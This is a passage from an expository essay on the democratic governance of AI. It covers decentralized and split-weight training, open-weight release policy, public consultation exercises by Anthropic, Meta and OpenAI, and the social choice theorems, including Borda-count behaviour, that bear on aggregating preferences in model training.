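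| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors' machines and some of the operator's | Pluralis, which used 500 billion tokens of educational web text |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 A100 chips in five American data centres | Macrocosmos |

In every case, the organiser made the decisions that shaped the model. Contributors were more like suppliers than members, in that they could refuse to take part, which would matter if enough of them left at once, but could not vote for different data or a different objective. Several of these networks are cryptocurrency projects, and Allen and colleagues note that many such projects have been "decentralized in name only".

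These models are also small compared with those of the leading developers. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for every token, so Covenant-72B needed about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, around one two-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Allen and colleagues add that the builders of such networks have focused on proving that distributed training works and have not yet shown where it can compete on cost.

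Marin, a research project at the non-profit Open Athena, takes the opposite approach, in which one team makes the decisions and everyone else can watch. In August 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active at a time, on 18 trillion tokens. The team documents the entire run publicly, including the design and the data, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). The team also predicted the model's score on a standard test before the end of pre-training, which it expected on 1 December, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The run depends on computing power donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife.

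An outsider has no vote in Marin, but can check far more of what its team did than a contributor to a closed project could. Someone who wants to know what a model learned from gains more from published data than from being allowed to contribute a graphics card to the training. Marin's training run also needs about five times as many calculations as Covenant-72B's did.

### A model that nobody holds whole

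In most training over the internet, each participant has a complete copy of the weights, so the group can no more withdraw the model than Moonshot can withdraw K3.1 Pro. Pluralis and Macrocosmos instead split the model among participants. A language model works in layers, each transforming the output of the one before. One participant can hold the first few layers and pass their output to the participant with the next few, and so on. Nobody needs to hold the whole model, so each machine needs less memory.

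TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* puts the rent for one of Orion's A100 chips at $1.25 an hour, and the rent for enough chips to hold a complete copy of the model at about $20 an hour. Each copy was therefore split across about 16 chips, and the run's 48 chips held three copies. The run reached roughly 65% of the speed of training in a single data centre.

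*Agora* presents splitting the model mainly as a way to pay for open participation. If nobody can obtain the full weights, outsiders must pay the network to use the model, and the contributors can share the income. Splitting also allows collective decisions that an open-weight release rules out. Members could vote on who may use the model, what to charge for it, whether to fine-tune it toward a new specification, and whether to shut it down. The vote would be binding because the model runs only when the holders of all its parts cooperate.

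Splitting a model among members may not stop someone from copying it. Suppose a network splits a finished model into 16 parts and gives each newcomer one at random. Someone who kept joining under new names would collect all 16 after about 54 attempts on average, and could then publish the whole model. To prevent this, the network would have to verify identities or make joining expensive, but members could still pool their parts. A competitor could also train its own model on the network's answers without seeing the weights.

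Splitting a model also gives a few people a veto. If only three members hold a given part, those three can stop the model for everyone, even if the majority objects. Giving copies of each part to more members would prevent this but make theft easier. Only the people who supplied hardware would vote, perhaps in proportion to their tokens. A nurse whose hospital relied on the model would have no say unless the network's rules gave her one.

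### When every AI obeys its own owner

Suppose every person had a capable AI that did exactly what they intended. Each person would control their own AI, but together they might still not control how AI affected them.

Suppose 100 farmers draw water from the same underground reservoir, and each has an AI that manages irrigation. Each farm earns $30,000 a year if they all pump moderately. A farm that pumps more adds $10,000 to its income but lowers the water table, which costs each of the 100 farms $200.

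| How many of the other 99 farms pump more | This farm's income if it pumps moderately | This farm's income if it pumps more |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $39,800 |
| 50 | $20,000 | $29,800 |
| All 99 | $10,200 | $20,000 |

A farm earns $9,800 more by pumping more, whatever the others do. An AI that serves its owner well will therefore pump more, and each of the 100 farms will end up with $20,000. Each would have $30,000 if a common rule held them all to moderate pumping. Every AI does what its owner wants, and more obedient or more intelligent models would not help, because the farmers have no way to reach a joint decision and make it binding.

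Each farmer would still gain $9,800 by breaking the rule even if the AIs negotiated it themselves, which they could probably do overnight. A farmer who holds the weights can also retrain an AI that refuses to break it. The farmers would need something outside the model to enforce the rule, such as a meter on every pump and a $10,000 fine, which would leave a cheat $200 worse off. Where people can measure the harm, they may be able to limit it without governing anyone's AI.

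Other harms are harder to measure, and one person could cause some of them. If one owner in a million wanted to use an AI to attack a power grid, giving unrestricted copies to a hundred million people would include about a hundred potential attackers, and fining them after an attack would not restore the electricity.

### One developer or many

The farmers' problem also affects companies. Bostrom's plan for worldwide shareholding could involve one leading AI company or several, and he observes that competition weakens each company's power over how AI affects the world. If one declines to build a profitable but harmful product, another may build it. Anyone who wants the government and the leading developer to have substantial influence therefore has a reason to prefer one company or very few. Bostrom notes that competition would also benefit customers by leaving companies with less of the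 profit, and he takes no side overall.

In his single-company version, governments could help the leader stay ahead by subsidizing it, restricting its competitors' chips, and waiving competition law so that it could buy those competitors. If the public directed that company, it could then decide not to build something and expect the decision to hold. The best argument for spreading AI widely is that a public that didn't direct the company would have no other company to turn to, and anyone who seized it would control all the advanced AI.

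When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, someone running downloaded weights could have kept working. That independence protects people from an abusive government, but it also makes it harder for a government to act when it has found a real danger.

People can also adapt a model they hold to needs that a large company would ignore. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster works under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Neither use gives anyone much power over other people, so there is little need for a common rule, and local control is better.

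The argument that rivals can check one another is less decisive. Moonshot says that open-weight models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Independent researchers can also examine the weights directly. But competing closed developers could expose one another's failures too, so the argument is a better case for having several developers than for publishing every model. And a thousand organisations that all run K3.1 Pro are poor checks on each other, because their copies probably miss the same problems.

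Seger and colleagues recommend deciding model by model whether to release the weights, after an assessment that includes how others might alter them. Developers would release the less dangerous models openly and hold back the most dangerous, at least at first, while giving researchers and auditors supervised access. This is better than a general rule for or against openness, since a speech model for te reo Māori and a system that can break into power grids have little in common. It works only if nearly every capable developer follows it, because even one developer's release can't be undone. A developer that holds back alone loses customers to one that publishes, so developers would need a binding agreement as much as the farmers do.

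## Asking people what the AI should do

Somebody has to find out what the public wants a binding rule for AI developers to require. Opinion polls help a little. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported in September that half of the voters in a new poll thought AI was moving too fast. But a poll like this doesn't show a developer what to change, and nobody has to act on it.

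A public process meant to steer an AI system has five steps. The organisers choose which decisions to put to the public, choose whom to ask, inform those people, collect their views, and settle in advance what the developer must do with the result. Several developers have run such exercises since 2023. They have become fairly good at informing people and collecting their views, but they have mostly kept control over which decisions the public is asked about and what they must do with the result.

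### Which decisions to put to the public

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) found that the people an AI system affects have a legitimate interest in decisions at every stage of its development, from whether to build it at all to how it behaves in use. Most public exercises so far have dealt only with behaviour, after the developer has made the other choices.

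One of their examples is a system that filters job applications. The table applies their stages to it, with invented questions.

| Decision | What laypeople could settle | What needs specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build it | May employers filter applications with AI, and what must the system prove first? | Testing whether it has proved it |
| Data | May it learn from past hiring decisions, or from applicants' social media? | Finding and cleaning the data |
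| Labels | What makes someone a good candidate? | Applying that standard to thousands of examples |
| Architecture | How much accuracy is worth giving up for decisions that people can understand? | Choosing a design that achieves this |
| Objective | How should it balance speed against fairness between groups? | Turning the balance into a formula |
| Behaviour in use | Must it give rejected applicants a reason? | Training and testing it to do so |

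Laypeople can answer the questions in the middle column once someone explains the consequences. For the specialist work, they may need representatives, such as regulators or advocacy groups, with enough expertise to check what the developer tells them. Architecture is the hardest case. Few people have a view on how many layers a model should have, and Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers can easily cite technical requirements to disregard public opinion. They suggest that experts first narrow the choice to workable designs, and that the public then choose among these or at least veto the worst.

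Permission to build can also be conditional. Suppose five panel members are asked what percentage of qualified applicants the filter may wrongly reject, and they answer 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. If the last member exaggerated by answering 100, the average would rise from 4.2% to 22.2%, but the median would stay at 3%. Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians for this reason. They also want a separate authorisation for each use, because companies often repurpose their systems. People who accept a language model for translating letters may not accept it for choosing whom to hire.

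Nobody can hold a vote on each answer a running system gives, so the public has to agree on general principles beforehand and leave the model to apply them.

A public process takes time and money, so not every decision deserves one. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, think the moral case is strongest when a decision affects third parties, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the time and expense. The safety threshold for releasing a powerful model meets this test, but the tone of someone's personal chatbot doesn't. Other decisions are too important for a company's panel. Even a thousand well-informed users would have no authority to decide for a country at war whether AI should identify bombing targets. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, argues that this is a question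 for "legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics".

### Writing a constitution in public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public control of technology, invited Americans to help "pick rules for our AI Chatbot". The result was Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults for *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), roughly matching the US population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large minority.

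Participants used Polis, a platform on which people vote on one another's statements. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start, and participants then submitted 1,127 of their own and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they judged irrelevant, which left 275. From these they chose statements with wide support in both of the opinion groups that emerged from the voting, until they had 95 ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule, although the organisers designed the scoring to stop a majority from overriding a smaller group.

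The organisers' judgement affected the result in other ways. They dropped the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot could not report anything. An AI agent with access to email can, so a panel today would need to discuss the statement.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what the model should do, whereas Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid.

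Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as human raters judged it | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as human raters judged it | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, the ratings used to compare chess players. The 22-point gap means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 times in 100. The gap was only just statistically significant, but the paper's abstract still slightly overstates the models' similarity by calling them equivalent on this test. On another test, the public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories, including disability.

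The public's model resembled the American public less in its political opinions than the other model did, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because it more often declined to give opinions. The participants probably wanted this, since they had asked for an impartial assistant. The model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

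The experiment did not directly test whether the model followed its principles, and participants never said what the model should do when two principles conflict. Anthropic had not committed to using the result, but it later used one clause, on the needs of people with disabilities, in training a model that it released.

### Discussing the question first

Voting on Polis takes little preparation, but Meta's Community Forums require more of participants. According to Meta, participants read briefing materials, discuss them online in groups of eight to ten with an automated moderator, and question a panel of experts. They take a survey before and after, so the organisers can see whether learning about a subject changed their minds. Meta helps with internet access and childcare where people need it. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps design and run the forums.

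Meta has held three forums on AI. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed which principles should guide how chatbots deal with users. A year later, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered how far AI agents should act on their own initiative and tailor themselves to each user. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed agents in a forum Meta held with Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash.

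The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for the 2025 forum, which makes it harder for the companies to steer the discussion. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to those tasks if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred to tell it about their culture themselves instead of having it guess from their location or language.

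These findings are sensible but general. A developer that knows people want to approve risky purchases still has to decide whether a $40 train ticket is risky. Meta also promises only that the results will "inform" its products and policies. The product change it cites as an example, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds, came from an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse.

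The lab planned a second industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies, and has since published findings on public attitudes toward AI wearables. Including more companies makes the forums more useful because people who dislike how one company's agent behaves can see whether its competitors heard the same complaint.

### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design and build prototype processes for asking people what AI should do. The prototypes ranged from video discussions to a body of case law for chatbots. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions. It then created a small team to continue the work, and in February 2025 its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

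OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller attempt. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. They did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's written specification for its models.

This makes disagreements easier to find. Almost everyone supports "honesty" as a principle, but two people who support it may rank the same four answers differently. The drawback is that somebody must then turn thousands of rankings into a rule. OpenAI did this in several steps:

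1. A reasoning model read the Model Spec and ranked the same answers as the participants.
2. Researchers looked for cases where people and the model disagreed.
3. In one version of the process, a model proposed changes to the text and tested whether they reduced the disagreement. In another, a researcher wrote the proposals and a model checked them against people's explanations.
4. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted, postponed or rejected each proposal.

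People agreed with the reasoning model about 80% of the time, but this figure may overstate their support for the specification. OpenAI had previously trained the model on data about human preferences, and it acknowledged that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the document. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

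LLMBase, an AI news site, reported that OpenAI adopted a clarification about political content but did not accept proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI had said that it was less likely to change its highest-priority rules. It never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said the company was still investing in collective alignment. The Collective Intelligence Project has tried another approach with Weval, a platform where people outside the labs can write tests for AI models. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports that these tests influenced how developers tuned models and planned releases in 2025. Customers can see when a model fails a public test, so its developer can't ignore the result as quietly as it could ignore a recommendation.

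### From advice to authority

All these exercises let the public give its views, but they differ in how much decision-making power the developer gave up. Ovadya and colleagues compare such arrangements using Democracy Levels, which are modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars and track how much power has moved from an organisation to a democratic process. For example, if a company needs rules on whether its AI may try to persuade people, the levels describe how much of that decision the democratic process controls.

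| Level | What happens to the rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | A public process makes recommendations, and the company decides what to do with them |
| 2 | A public process writes rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure it fixed beforehand |
| 3 | The rules take effect and the company has no veto, provided they are lawful and feasible |
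| 4 | A binding process also starts automatically in set circumstances, such as before each new model |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run |

One company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues themselves assigned levels to Collective Constitutional AI, the Community Forums and Meta's Oversight Board, a group of appointed experts who rule on disputed posts. The OpenAI levels below apply the same definitions.

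| Exercise | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Moving from 0 to 1 | The public's principles shaped a research model, and Anthropic chose what to use afterwards |
| Community Forums | 1 | Results inform decisions that Meta makes |
| Democratic Inputs grants | 0 | The grants paid for methods and were not tied to any decision |
| 2025 collective alignment survey | 1 | OpenAI chose the questions and reviewed the proposals internally |
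| Oversight Board, individual posts | 4 | Meta has committed in advance to follow the rulings |
| Oversight Board, general policy | 1 | Meta can decline the advice |

Anthropic could have reached Level 2 by publishing, before anyone voted, how it would merge statements and on what grounds it could reject them. It could have reached Level 3 by promising to adopt the result. It could have done either with the same website and sample size.

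A higher level is not always better. Giving binding power to a badly informed panel could be worse than asking for its advice, and the Oversight Board has real authority over posts even though Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of a process, including whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the organisation can bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and trusts it.

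A binding process can fail when too few people take part. In 2009 Facebook, as Meta was then called, promised users a vote on any proposed policy change that attracted enough comments. The result would bind the company if 30% of active users voted. On paper this was close to Level 4. In December 2012 about 88% of voters opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes, but only about 670,000 of Facebook's billion users had voted, and the threshold was about 300 million. Facebook went ahead with the changes. A panel chosen by lot avoids this problem, because a thousand people can represent a billion without the rest having to vote.

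### What nobody asked the panels

Critics object that these exercises are only advisory, and the levels support this. They also object that the organisers take the system's existence for granted. Anthropic asked people to pick rules for "our AI Chatbot", and Meta and its partners asked where users saw the most value in AI agents. A participant who thought the company should not build the product could not have changed the outcome by saying so.

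Daly (2026) argues in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that people can have a lot of freedom to choose among the options on a screen but little influence over what those options are. She notes that OpenAI itself has called for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI. The company's 2025 survey included no decision about whether to train or release a model.

A developer would struggle to run a good consultation on whether to build an AI system at all, because its staff would write the briefing materials and participants would have good reason to doubt that the company would accept a "no". In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) therefore calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published recommendations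 for the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, wants to put such assemblies at the centre of international decisions. An independent assembly could ask whether a system should be built, but no developer would have to obey it unless governments gave it legal force.

### Speed, expertise and shareholders

One reason for developers to keep the final decision is speed. The results of Meta's October 2023 and October 2024 forums each came out the following April, and a company may release several models in that time. In an emergency, such as the discovery that a model is helping people to make a weapon, nobody should wait for a forum. Ovadya and colleagues accept that emergencies count against a higher level, but deny that democratic processes must be slow. A company could recruit and brief a standing panel in advance and use it for the specification, which changes less often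 than the models.

Lack of expertise is a stronger reason to keep the public out of some decisions than others. OpenAI's reviewers rightly considered risks that participants could not see in the examples, such as a permissive rule allowing mass manipulation. But participants overlooked these risks partly because OpenAI had shown them one conversation at a time. Citizens' assemblies deal with this by having experts explain such risks before anyone votes. Ovadya and colleagues agree that laypeople should not make technical decisions, just as they should not diagnose patients. But laypeople can still decide what they want AI to do, as patients decide whether to have an operation.

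The legal objection is that directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, so they can't hand the company's decisions to outsiders. This limits how far a company can go alone, and a panel's decision could never oblige it to break the law. But companies routinely bind themselves by contract, and Meta gave the Oversight Board the final say on individual posts. Anthropic and OpenAI have more legal room to share decisions because they are public benefit corporations. Ovadya and colleagues add that sharing power could harm a company less than losing the public's trust or facing new regulation. That may be true, but it gives a company little reason to accept a decision that would cost it billions.

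The objections justify keeping some decisions at Level 1, but they don't explain why nearly every exercise has stayed there. A company could, for example, let a panel write its rules on political content for two years, subject to a veto on published safety grounds. The panel would have time to deliberate and would need little technical knowledge, and directors could still prevent a disaster.

### Who counts as the public

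Anyone who asks the public what an AI should do must first decide who counts as the public. Anthropic's exercise covered American adults, although people in many countries use its models. OpenAI's covered 19 countries, but participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

The composition of these samples matters more than their size, because even a large sample can mislead if it leaves out people whose views differ from those of the people included. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a result within about three percentage points of the truth 19 times in 20, whether it represents a city or the world. With about 250 people in each country, as in the 2025 industry forum, the margin for each country is about six points.

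Suppose a developer asks people whether its chatbot should write jokes about religion when a user requests them, and 75% of Americans say yes but only 45% of people elsewhere do.

| Who is in the sample | Share who say yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Americans only | 75% | Allow the jokes |
| One-third Americans | 55% | Allow the jokes |
| 4.2% Americans, as in the world's population | 46% | Refuse them |

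The answer changes once Americans make up less than a sixth of the sample. A statistician could correct the second sample by counting each American's answer about one-eleventh as much as anyone else's. But this would not account for people the organisers never asked. If those who can't read English are more religious than those who can, the corrected figure would still be too high.

Whether a world sample is the fairest choice depends on how far a decision's effects reach. A national sample is better when the effects stay mostly within one country. India and China together have about 35% of the world's people, and Icelanders might reasonably object if a majority elsewhere decided what jokes their chatbot could tell. But it is hard to justify leaving any country out of a decision to release a model that could help someone cause a pandemic.

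A system's users are not always the people it affects most. An employer uses the job filter, but its mistakes harm the applicants. Daly points to residents near a proposed data centre, at a time when data centres' electricity demand is growing by 17% a year. Those residents might never use the chatbot the centre runs. Children use chatbots too, but Anthropic's sample included only adults.

Bachmann and colleagues don't specify exactly who the stakeholders are, because that depends on the system. They suggest that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight at some stages, and that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set the weights. If the developer appoints the first council, it can influence every later decision through that choice. It would be better to draw the members by lot from the places the system affects and have an outside body run the draw.

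## Why many preferences do not add up to one instruction

Even with a perfect sample of the right people, a developer would have many different answers and only one model to train. Someone has to choose a rule for turning those answers into one instruction. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, shows that no rule can meet several reasonable requirements all at once.

Combining many people's preferences causes little trouble when there are two options, but difficulties begin with a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for two options, majority rule is the only method that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when voters change their minds, so that one voter's switch can break a tie.

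### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose three equally large groups jointly own a medical chatbot and must decide how it handles questions about drug doses. It could give a full answer, give only general information, or refuse.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Full answer | General information | Refusal |
| Insurers | General information | Refusal | Full answer |
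| Doctors | Refusal | Full answer | General information |

The doctors prefer the chatbot to refuse dosing questions, but they think a vague answer is more dangerous than a complete one. Patients and doctors prefer a full answer to general information, patients and insurers prefer general information to refusal, and insurers and doctors prefer refusal to a full answer. Two-thirds of the owners would therefore vote to replace any policy with one of the others. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described how majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when each group's ranking is consistent.

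A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the owners first choose between a full answer and general information, then compare the winner with refusal, they end up with refusal. If they start with general information against refusal, they end up with a full answer. If they start with refusal against a full answer, they end up with general information. A developer that designs the ballot could get any of the three results by choosing the order, even if every vote is counted correctly.

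Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows, and a chatbot can answer a question in countless ways. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, studied a model in which each person's ranking is partly random. With at least three people, the chance of a cycle among the answers approaches certainty very quickly as answers are added. A clear winner, an answer that would beat each of the others in a majority vote, also becomes rare, so the problem isn't limited to cycles among bad answers. With three people, a hundred times as many answers makes a clear winner roughly a tenth as likely. Real people agree more than this model assumes, since nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to gibberish.

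Cycles can also arise when the "voters" are standards instead of people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters comparing AI models, and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a general-knowledge test. A subject counted if any set of three of the six measures produced even one cycle, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find but doesn't show that they usually affect which model comes first.

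### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that replacing majority voting with another rule cannot solve the problem completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- **Social ordering.** It produces a collective ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
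- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No one person's preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

When a finite group of two or more people ranks three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. The proof shows that any rule that meets the first four has a dictator. A set of people is decisive if the collective ranking follows them whenever they agree, even if everyone else disagrees. The unanimity condition makes the whole group decisive.

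The first step shows that a group that can impose its view on one pair of options can do so on every pair. Suppose a group gets its way when it prefers a full answer to general information and everyone else prefers the reverse. Now suppose its members rank a full answer first, general information second and refusal third, while everyone else puts general information first. The collective ranking places a full answer above general information, because the group gets its way, and general information above refusal, because everyone agrees. It must therefore place a full answer above refusal. The others could have ranked those two either way, so by independence the group also gets its way whenever it prefers a full answer to refusal. Similar arguments cover the other pairs.

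The second step shrinks the group. Split a decisive group into two parts. Give the first part the patients' ranking from the table, the second part the insurers' ranking, and everyone outside the group the doctors' ranking. Both parts prefer general information to refusal, so the collective ranking does too. There are then two possibilities:

1. The collective ranking places a full answer above refusal. Only the first part wanted this, so the first part is decisive.
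2. It does not. A full answer is then below general information, which only the second part wanted, so the second part is decisive.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

Every rule for directing an AI therefore violates at least one condition. Majority voting between pairs of options does not always produce a ranking. Letting one owner settle every conflict gives the AI consistent instructions but violates non-dictatorship.

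### Reasons to vote dishonestly

The chatbot's owners may also have a reason to misstate their preferences. When the first vote is between a full answer and general information, honest voting leads to refusal, which the patients like least. If the patients instead vote in the first round for general information, their second choice, it wins that round and then defeats refusal.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any rule that accepts every possible set of rankings, always picks a single winner without using chance, and can pick any of at least three options. Every such rule is either a dictatorship or sometimes lets somebody do better by misreporting their ranking.

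The theorem doesn't show how often people will have a chance to gain by misreporting their preferences, or how often they will notice it. To benefit, the patients had to know how the others would vote. A thousand strangers ranking a chatbot's answers would rarely know this, but large shareholders who discuss their plans before a meeting might. An organised campaign could also tell its supporters how to misreport, so a developer shouldn't publish running totals while a vote is open.

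### A constitution that contradicts itself

A model's constitution is a set of linked statements, so voting on it raises a further problem. Suppose the constitution tells the model to help with a request if and only if it is lawful and harmless. Three groups of equal size judge requests to copy a neighbour's house key.

| Group | Is it lawful? | Is it harmless? | Should the model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
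| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The constitution forbids the model from refusing a request that is both lawful and harmless. Every group applies this rule correctly, yet different majorities hold that the request is lawful, that it is harmless, and that the model should refuse it.

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) traces how it became known as the discursive dilemma, and how the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit turned it into an impossibility theorem. List and Pettit proved that, for linked questions like these, no rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of individual judgements, count everyone equally, decide each statement by the same standard using only people's judgements on that statement, and always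 give complete and consistent results.

The example shows why. If people count equally and the same standard applies to every statement, only the number of groups accepting a statement matters. If two of the three groups are enough, the rule accepts "lawful" and "harmless", so it must also accept "help". But two groups accept "don't help", so the rule must accept that too, which is a contradiction. If two groups are not enough, the rule does not accept "lawful", so to be complete it must accept "not lawful". Only one group supports "not lawful", so one group must be enough. The rule must then also accept "help", which contradicts "not lawful".

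List (2012) points out that the dilemma generalises Condorcet's cycle, because a ranking is a set of linked judgements, such as "refusal is better than a full answer". The practical remedy is to stop treating all statements alike. The groups could vote only on the premises, lawfulness and harmlessness, and let the constitution determine the rest, in which case the model would help. Or they could vote only on whether to help, and the model would refuse. Voting on the premises is usually better for a constitution, because the model will have to apply the same premises to cases nobody voted on. But the model will then sometimes do what most people would reject if asked directly.

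Developers often leave a model to decide which principles prevail in a conflict. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, participants voted on statements one at a time and never said which should take priority. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes a way to detect such gaps. Researchers keep the principles fixed and combine the verdicts from each in several ways, such as by majority vote, by order of priority, or by having an AI judge read the whole text. They then count how often the results differ. Frequent differences mean that the judge is supplying rules that the constitution leaves out.

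### Preference training is already a vote

Most preference training involves no official vote. Developers simply fit a reward model to the comparisons that people, known as annotators, have made. The usual method assumes that every answer *a* has a reward r(*a*), and that people choose between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(*a* beats *b*) = exp(r(*a*)) / (exp(r(*a*)) + exp(r(*b*)))

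Here exp(r) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Only the gap between the rewards matters. If the gap is zero, each answer wins half the time. If *a*'s reward is higher by 1, *a* wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, *a* wins 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared set of rewards. When annotators want different things, training still produces one set, so it must weigh some people's wishes against others'. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any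 reward.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, briefly prove that the best-fitting rewards rank answers by Borda count. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate, because otherwise a small change to its reward would improve the match with the data. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted average, so answers that win more often on average must have higher rewards. An answer's average win rate is its Borda count on a different scale.

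Suppose five people compare three letters of complaint that a chatbot has drafted to a landlord. Letter A is blunt, B is polite and C is a standard form. Three people rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A beats each of the others by 3 votes to 2, so it is the clear majority winner. But the Borda counts are:

- A: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
- B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
- C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

The reward model therefore prefers B. If C's reward is set at 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55.

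| Comparison | People who prefer the first letter | Prediction of the fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions match each letter's average but predict the wrong winner between A and B. More data would not help, because the model already has the exact percentages.

B is not obviously the wrong choice, since two people like A least and nobody likes B least. Halpern and colleagues write that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable answers, and that critics say it rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the right complaint, which is that developers are using a voting rule, often without intending to.

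Because nobody deliberately chose the rule, small technical decisions can change the winner. A would beat B if C were left out of the comparisons, which violates Arrow's independence condition. This matters because a model usually generates the answers that people compare. Adding a near-copy has a similar effect. If the chatbot also drafts a paraphrase of A that everyone ranks just below A, then A beats B by 11 points to 9. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but somebody must still decide which answers count as close.

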